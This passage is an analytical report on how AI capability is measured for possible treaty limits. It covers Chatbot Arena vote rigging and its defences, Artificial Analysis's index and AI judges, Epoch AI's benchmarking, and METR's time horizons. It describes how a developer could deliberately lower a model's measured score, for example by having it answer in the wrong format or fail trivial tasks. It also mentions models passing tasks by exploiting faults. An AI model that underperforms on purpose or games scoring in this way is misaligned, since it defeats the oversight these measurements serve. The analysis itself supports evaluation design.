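| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
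| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of votes needed to move a model's rating depends heavily on how many votes it already has. Near even odds, each extra win raises the rating of a model with n votes by roughly 350/n points. A hundred dishonest wins would therefore lift a new model with 3,000 votes by about 11 points, but one with 72,000 votes by only half a point. New models' ratings are the easiest to move, and developers benefit most from a high rating at launch.

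The researchers estimated that an attack on an arena with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the model. Chatbot Arena already had defences, including bot detection and limits on voting speed, and was adding logins and more bot checks. One defence the researchers examined was to reject or discount reused prompts. This would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, so moving from second place to first would cost about $99,000, and moving from fifth to first about $450,000. These sums would deter a hobbyist, but a large AI company could easily afford them.

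The researchers also tested a statistical check for users whose votes differed from everyone else's. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly altered ratings made these attackers detectable but the leaderboard less accurate. The researchers accept that no defence would stop someone with enough money to hire many real people.

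Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. Because the software fits all the ratings together, a vote between two other models also slightly affects the position of the model the attacker wants to promote. In their simulations, 20,000 rigged battles raised a model by about four places on average if the attacker voted only when that model appeared, and by about ten if the attacker voted in every battle. Min and colleagues count every battle, so these battle counts are comparable to the prompts in the table above. Some gains in rank took only hundreds of votes. However, most of the models they promoted were small and far from the top, and the same effort would probably gain fewer places near first.

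They tried three defences:

- Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack.
- The check for unusual voters worked until the attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
- Discarding votes that contradicted established win rates still left the more efficient attacks with a gain of six or seven places, even at the strictest setting. This filter would also throw out honest votes for a model that the public had underrated.

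It is unclear whether anyone has rigged the real leaderboard. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators were not aware of any attempt. Outsiders can do little to check, because the operators remove suspicious votes before they release the data, as Singh and colleagues note.

The order at the top can change even if every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then deleted them and refitted the ratings exactly. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. Leaderboards that used AI judges were generally no more robust. MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, was considerably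 more robust.

This result is less damaging to arenas than it sounds, because two votes can barely change a rating and so can swap two models only if they were almost tied. Huang and colleagues found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gap between the ratings. The two-vote result is a strong reason not to attach consequences to ranking first, in a treaty or anywhere else, but it matters much less for a rule based on a rating with its margin of error.

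### Arena's rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of having an "unstated policy" that let a few favoured companies test many private versions. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. LMSYS did publish the procedure for private testing in 2024, but Arena's reply also promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which implies that the rules had not been clear about this. Some developers may also not have known about the policy. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, although such laboratories also have fewer models to test.

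Another complaint was that the arena retired models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing visitors 205 of 243 public models, but its official list of retired models had only 47. Retiring a model can affect the ratings of those that remain. In a simulation of four models, the researchers shifted visitors' prompts from one kind of task to another, and withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. That would not be enough for a monitoring body that used old models as fixed reference points, because it would need those models to stay in the comparisons.

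The researchers mainly asked Arena to publish the score of every version it tests, with no option to retract, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has not adopted either proposal. Its 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions under code names, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its rating has settled. Arena defends the practice by arguing that companies try out many versions internally anyway, and that testing them on its site gives the public a say in which ones go forward.

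Arena has done more to limit the effect of luck. In its reply to the paper, it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena (2026) goes further in the policy it last updated on 30 April, which marks the score of any model with pre-release votes as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but doesn't give a number. Preliminary scores still appear in the ranking. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was eighth with a preliminary score in the September table that IT之家 published.

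Under the same policy, a developer cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the result. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days after launch or lose its place on the leaderboard. These rules make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use, but readers still cannot tell from them whether a new entry was the developer's only candidate or the most popular of 27.

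### Lowering a rating

Arena's rules do little to stop a party to an agreement from keeping its rating low. The party could submit a weaker model or none at all. It could also test several versions privately and release the least popular. Even if it tested 27 identical copies, releasing the lowest-rated one would lower the initial rating by about 13 points through chance alone. Arena also lets the developer choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the visitor's message, and a developer could use it to ask for short, unhelpful answers. If a released model still scored too high, the developer could close public access within 30 days, and Arena would then remove the model from the leaderboard under its policy.

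All of this can happen with honest voters. The vote-rigging studies show that an attacker can lower a model's rating as well as raise it, but a developer that controls the model doesn't need to rig votes to do so. An agreement that relied on arena ratings would need its own rules about which models each party must submit and in what configuration, and a way to detect undeclared models.

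## How Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI run their own tests

A developer has less control over its score when an outside evaluator runs the test. The evaluator sends the same questions to each model's API, with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts, and scores all the answers by the same rules. The developer still controls the model behind the API, but it no longer decides how many attempts the model gets or which score to publish.

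Such details can decide which model scores higher. When Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, the multiple-choice academic exam, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Google had Gemini write 32 worked answers to each question and used the most common one if enough of them agreed, while GPT-4 gave a single answer after five example questions. Google's technical report also compared the models fairly, by giving results for both under each method. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 answers, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with one.

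### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of scores on nine tests, with each of four categories given a quarter of the weight. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks × attempts | Scoring | Weight |
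|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Writes business documents from a mass of files | 91 × 1 | AI judges | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows in simulated office software | 657 × 1 | Automatic checks | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 × 5 | AI judge | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real open-source programs | 132 × 3 | Automatic tests and AI judge | 15% |
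| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical jobs from a command line | 66 × 3 | Automatic tests | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows | 70 × 3 | Automatic tests | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | Automatic grading | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts or admits ignorance | 3,000 × 1 | AI judge with answer key | 15% |
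| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions in many fields | 1,000 × 1 | AI judge with answer key | 10% |

If the connection to a model fails, the software retries up to 30 times. Staff review any question that still has no answer, and Artificial Analysis does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted. If a test allows several attempts, the score is the average of all of them, so a model that solves a physics problem in three of five attempts gets 60% for it.

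Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck in a single run, but not the error that comes from using a small number of tasks. If the tasks were a random sample from a much larger pool, and a model either could or could not do each one, the index would have a standard error of about 1.5 points at the scores of current leading models. Nearly all of that error would come from the two coding tests and the two science tests. In the first results for version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. Some of the error cancels when two models take the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence of which is more capable in general.

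The index's weights reflect a judgment about what matters. Each physics problem in CritPt counts for 0.25 index points, 50 times as much as each factual question in AA-Omniscience, which counts for 0.005. Six different models led at least one of the nine tests when version 5 came out, so other weights could easily have put a different model first. Artificial Analysis describes the index as reflecting "real-world usage today". That makes it better suited to people choosing a model to buy than to an agreement concerned with one dangerous ability.

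Even identical treatment involves choices that affect the scores:

- HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. A model that cannot read images gets only the text of these questions, and Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. This can cost such a model up to 2.7 index points.
- The CritPt score leaves out 30 of the 70 problems, because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the easier 30, the same set of answers would be worth 84% on the full test.
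- For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text of each document itself. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original file through each developer's document feature and uses a different AI judge. The tasks are the same, but Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

### AA-Briefcase, from sandbox to score

Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase itself. The company's *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks, which professionals from companies such as Google and McKinsey helped write. The source files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other.

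A model starts each task in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet connection. The sandbox holds that week's files and the assignment, which might be to build a financial model or prepare a board presentation. The model can run commands and code, and can view images if it accepts them. It has up to 500 turns to produce and submit the files, or to report that the task is impossible. Each task is a separate run, and later tasks may come with standard versions of earlier work, so a model's mistakes in one week don't carry over to the next.

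Scoring has three parts. In the first, an AI judge marks the submission pass or fail on each of a list of specific requirements. The judge sees the submitted files but not the sources they cite, and its instructions are to accept citations that are present, specific and well formed, so a convincing but invented citation could pass. In the other two parts, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task, deciding in one which has the better analysis and in the other which looks more professional.

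Artificial Analysis turns all three results into ratings. For the checklist, it stages artificial matches between models on the basis of their results. It then fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for mistakes by the judges. In the standard form of this method,

P(judge picks A) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

where p is the Bradley-Terry chance that A should win, and η is the chance that the judge names the right winner. If η is 0.9 and A should win 80% of the time, A will actually win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The ordinary method would read this as a lead of about 182 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the true lead of 241. Artificial Analysis estimates η from past judgments and sets the scale by fixing GPT-5.5, at medium effort, at 1,000 points.

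For the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1,811 points, which would contribute about 9.8 of the 15 index points available. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1,796, and the two confidence intervals overlapped.

A high rating does not mean that the work is correct. When the test launched in June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Running it cost more than $31 per task, or about $2,800 for all 91 tasks, and a monitoring body could easily afford that.

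### AI models as judges

Two of the three parts of AA-Briefcase work much like a preference arena, except that the tasks are fixed and private and the public cannot vote. The judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from three of the companies whose models compete.

Arena found that AI judges favour their own answers, which is a reason for concern here. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis draws one judge from a panel of three for each comparison.

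Using a panel of judges reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge picks its own company's submission 60% of the time when the two are equally good. If it judged every comparison, that company's models would gain an undeserved lead of about 70 points. If it judged a third of them and the other judges were neutral, the lead would be about 23 points. If two companies had equally biased judges on the panel, neither would gain on the other, but both would gain on Meta and Alibaba, which have no judge. Crowd-BT would not correct this, because it allows for random mistakes but not for consistent bias towards one company.

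The results do not look like simple favouritism. In early December, Anthropic's models held ten of the top fifteen places, counting each effort setting separately. OpenAI also has a judge on the panel, but its models held none of those places. One judge in three scoring its own company's models too highly could not produce this pattern, so most of Anthropic's lead probably comes from better work or from a style that all three judges score highly.

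Shared taste among judges is the harder problem, because adding more judges with the same taste does not help. Artificial Analysis publishes its grading prompts and names its judges, which are all commercial models. A developer could pay to have them compare millions of practice answers and train its own model on the results, which would be much cheaper than recruiting human voters. The damage to the index would be limited, however, because an undeserved 100 rating points on AA-Briefcase would add only 0.75 index points.

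AI judges also do some or all of the grading on four other tests, and the judge is always an OpenAI model. Together with AA-Briefcase, these four tests carry 60% of the index's weight. Most of their grading depends less on the judge's taste, because the judge compares an answer with a key or checks a specific requirement.

A change of graders in August 2026 gives some evidence of how much the choice of grader matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced separate graders from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google with one newer OpenAI model on three tests that made up about 30% of the index. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point. The largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, though the new grader may not explain all of it because Artificial Analysis updated another test at the same time. A grader that strongly favoured OpenAI would probably have helped OpenAI's models most.

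Artificial Analysis also had to replace two of its judges, both Google models, in the first half of 2026 because Google had retired them. A monitoring body that needed the same judge for years would want to hold the model's weights itself. Otherwise, a company subject to the agreement could retire or alter the model that grades its work.

### Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs some of the tests on its Benchmarking Hub itself and collects scores for others from official leaderboards and similar sources. It is confident in its own runs but says it knows less about how the collected scores were produced, and it relies on the tests' creators to check them. Only some of the hub's scores are therefore independent measurements, so readers need to check the source of each one.

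Epoch runs its own tests with Inspect, the UK government's open-source evaluation software. It tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch records every prompt, answer and score, and visitors can read these records in a public log viewer. It withholds the logs for MATH Level 5 because of copyright discussions, and it shows only ten public questions from FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems.

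Public logs help outsiders see why a model failed. Three older models, including Yi-34B-Chat, scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. They scored so low because Epoch's software gave no points to answers that weren't in the required format, the word "Answer" followed by a letter. On the same test, Artificial Analysis's software tries eight other patterns if it cannot find an answer in the expected format, so the two evaluators could give very different scores to the same answers. Strict marking would also make it easy for a developer bound by a capability limit to lower its model's score, by having the model give correct answers in the wrong format.

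### How much the settings matter

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is about 20 correct answers.

Chance cannot explain the gap, because sixteen runs produce 3,168 answers, and an average of that many varies randomly by less than one percentage point. The rest of Epoch's 3-point margin of error comes from the particular questions on the test, which were the same for both. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones mattered, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature (how random the model's word choices are). If a treaty had set a limit of 60%, the model would have passed one version of the test and failed the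 other without anyone cheating.

The harness, the software that runs the model, also affects scores, particularly for agents. On its Terminal-Bench page, Epoch AI therefore reports a separate result for each pairing of a model with an agent program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Artificial Analysis instead runs every model with the same program, mini-swe-agent. This makes models easier to compare, but a model may do better with software its developer designed for it. For a capability limit, the best result from several harnesses would be more informative than a result from one neutral harness.

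In current models, the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At low effort, it scores one point below the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. A capability limit that named a model but not an effort setting would leave a 23-point range open to dispute for this model. Maximum effort is the natural choice because anyone with access to the model could use it, although evaluators can only choose from the settings the developer offers.

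### A scale that keeps changing

The Intelligence Index changes too much from year to year to serve as a treaty limit, which has to keep the same meaning. Artificial Analysis introduced at least ten versions between January and early December 2026, counting small corrections. None of the tests in the January version remains in its original form.

Artificial Analysis has good commercial reasons to update its index, because a test no longer helps customers choose between leading models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. In September, it said that it had delayed changes to keep the index stable during major launches, but that leading models were now improving too fast for it to wait (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also wanted more private tests, which carried 60% of the index's weight by version 5.

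The changes moved existing models' scores a long way. The table combines the results Artificial Analysis published in June (2026), July (2026) and September with those already given for August and October.

| Model | Versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 (June to August) | Version 4.3 (September) | Version 5 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | |
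| GPT-6 Astra | | 53 | 57 |

Suppose a treaty had set a limit of 55 points in the summer. Because the tests changed, the first three models would have been over the limit in August and within it in September, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger model, would have been within it in September and over it in October.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not make scores from different versions comparable, because a new version changes some models' scores more than others. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the gap was 12 points if a model whose weights had not yet been released counts as open, and 26 points if only models with weights already available count. A government using the index to judge how far open models lag could reach very different conclusions depending on which version and which definition of "open" it chose.

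A monitoring body could freeze one version. This would work better for enforcing a limit than for ranking models, since a test on which all the strongest models score 95% can still show that they exceed a limit of 60%. The main danger is that the questions leak over time, which would raise scores and could make a compliant model appear to break the limit.

### Joining different tests on one scale

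Statistical methods can link old and new tests without freezing either. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many tests into one number per model. Epoch developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. It resembles item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. A simple version predicts

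score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the curve flattens near 0% and 100%, where a test reveals little.

The method works because some models take more than one test. Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. The formula then rates the hard test 3 units more difficult. Now suppose model A takes only the easy test and scores 90%, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 40%. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, A's capability is about 2.2 and B's is about 2.6, so B is ahead despite its lower score.

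This also shows how an error can spread. If the linking model had seen the easy test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, the true difference in difficulty would be only 2 units. B's capability would then be about 1.6, below A's, even though neither A nor B had seen any questions. Epoch's index has many links between tests, so one bad score would distort the results much less than it does here.

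Evidence suggests that contamination can distort such a scale without much affecting the order of the models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 test scores to measure how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI was falling. Leaving out tests flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline decline of 0.73. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a numerical limit is safe, because models can cross the limit without changing rank.

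Epoch also refits its whole index as it adds models and tests, so earlier scores can shift by a few points, according to Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI progress. Globaia switched to Epoch's index in November because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023. Since October, Artificial Analysis has offered its own long-run measure, the Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as another estimate based on item response theory.

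A ten-point gap may not represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon has units that are constant in this way. A treaty can partly avoid the problem by defining its limit by reference to a particular model. Epoch's index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a limit of 150 would mean "no more capable than GPT-5" after every refit. A limit of 160 would not be tied to a model, so a refit could move a model from one side of it to the other.

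## How METR measures capability in hours of human work

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, reports AI capability in hours of skilled human work, a more familiar unit than points on a capability index, which have no meaning outside that index. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time.

The hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

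### Timing people, then models

Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest just under 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as pass or fail.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. If nobody tried a task or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with estimated times at 29%.

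To test a model, METR connects it to agent software that gives it tools, adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main set. METR has tried developers' own agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and found no significant difference from its standard software. Reviewers check for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a fault in the task, and re-score them where necessary. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

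The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR assumes that a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. For each model, the software chooses the h and b that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so 16 variations on one theme count as much as four unrelated tasks.

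The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of h = 10 hours and b = 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 10 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about one hour. Its 90% horizon is about 15 minutes, and it would still succeed about 30% of the time on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. These values are close to METR's March 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which were about 12 hours at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%. An agreement that set a limit in hours would therefore also have to specify a success rate, since the same model's horizon can be ten times longer at 50% than at 80%.

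Extending the formula to a 99% success rate gives this model a horizon of 17 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would depend on many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore be entirely reliable at a particular two-hour task that worries the parties to an agreement.

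### What an hour leaves out

Hours of human work are an attractive unit for a treaty because a minister who doesn't know what 58 points on an index means can picture a day's work by a software engineer. METR can also retire easy tasks and add hard ones while still reporting hours. Its estimates go back to GPT-2, a 2019 model with a time horizon of about two seconds.

A model's measured time horizon can change when METR changes its tasks, even though the unit stays the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that in January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed many of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. GPT-5 would have been under a three-hour limit before the change and over it afterwards. Both of its confidence intervals included three hours,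 so neither set of tasks could establish whether it exceeded the limit.

METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are tidier than real work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

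Two comparisons from November 2026 suggest that the gap is still large. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from Epoch's capability index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation and from differences in how the companies define success, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much harder real work is. Still, a reader who takes a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model could be far wrong.

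Outside software, how long a task takes a human may not predict how hard it is for a model. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks, and expects time horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The software tasks are reasonably close to the subject of an agreement about cyberattacks or automated AI research, but the time horizon would be a very indirect measure for an agreement about biological weapons.

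### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs both shorter and longer tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of these and estimated how long the rest take. Only five tasks in the set are estimated at 16 hours or more.

Those five tasks are too few to determine the horizon precisely. As a simplified example, suppose they all take 20 hours, b is 0.6 as before, and no other tasks affect the estimate. A model that solves two of the five gets a horizon of about 10 hours, and one that solves three gets about 39. METR's real estimates are steadier because the fit also uses the shorter tasks, but that stability depends on assuming that the curve keeps its shape where there are almost no tasks to check it.

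By early 2026 the best models had reached this region, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's central estimate was 12 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, did not take that figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, partly because the completion times for so many of the long tasks were guesses. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

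If horizons double every 3.6 months, the most recent estimate of the pace, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview covers nearly ten months of progress and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 about thirteen. Comparisons between two models are more reliable than these widths suggest. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random, so most of the width reflects uncertainty about which tasks belong in the set, which affects both models in much the same way. That uncertainty remains in full when a monitoring body compares one model with a fixed number of hours.

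It would also have to specify who has the burden of proof. With a limit of 20 hours, Claude Mythos Preview would pass if inspectors had to show that it was over the limit, but fail if its developer had to show that it was under.

### How much depends on the statistics

With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis affect the results more. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software. The software penalised steep curves, a common way to stabilise estimates, but the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. A model that succeeds on most of the tasks has its 50% point near the longest tasks in the set, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the strongest models' horizons. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

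METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, because it was closest to the end of the task set.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the March correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
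| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors and leaving out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon falls even though the model gets credit for tasks it failed. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at longer tasks and 80% at shorter ones. With those failures removed, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Under a treaty, a developer could therefore lower its model's 80% horizon by having it fail a small share of trivial tasks, though near the top of the task set this would also tend to raise the 50% horizon. Inspectors would be more likely to notice if they looked at both horizons and at the easy failures themselves.

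The adjustment for errors in the human times depends on how widely those times vary. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much variation, the tasks listed as longest are likely to include some whose times are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR considers the size of this effect very uncertain and could not rule out that correcting for it would reduce those horizons by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

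Another re-analysis found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out everyone who gave up or ran out of time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took the failures into account, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

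That makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast capability is growing than of whether a particular model's horizon exceeds a given number of hours. But the growth rate also depends somewhat on the tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original task set and 131 days with Time Horizon 1.1.

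### Whether ten times longer means ten times harder

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but could never fall as tasks got longer.

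The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

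Nguyen and Fithian checked that they were not just fitting noise by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them from the rest. On average, their versions beat the standard one on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide, so the re-analysis barely changes current estimates. It also does not challenge the exponential trend.

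In their main version, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore work better as scores on a general scale of software ability than as literal hours. The ranking and the trend would still hold, but a legal limit written in hours would be much less appealing.

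The more serious warning is that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours, where the data stop. If the curve flattened again, a model could go from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon with only a small improvement, and if it steepened, a large improvement would barely lengthen the horizon.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR extended its measurements into that range with new results on public models, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set, TH2, includes some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. Horizons are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that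 take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling that METR first reported in March 2025. The new figures fit the old ones fairly well. Seven months of growth at the new rate, starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, gives about 46 hours, close to a working week.

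A working week is still a rough figure. Recent estimates from Time Horizon 1.1 were often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If the new estimates are no more precise, a figure of 40 hours could mean anything from 20 to 80.

The full title of the November update includes the words "are getting harder to measure" about these capabilities, and one likely reason is the amount of work needed to time people. Four attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks would take 200 working weeks, or about four years of one person's time, even if everybody succeeded. Estimating the times takes much less work but brings back the errors described above. METR staff have pointed out that few jobs of more than 16 hours are fully self-contained, so the longer a task is, the harder it is to keep it both realistic and easy to score.

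METR has responded partly by testing judgement, which automatic scoring measures badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

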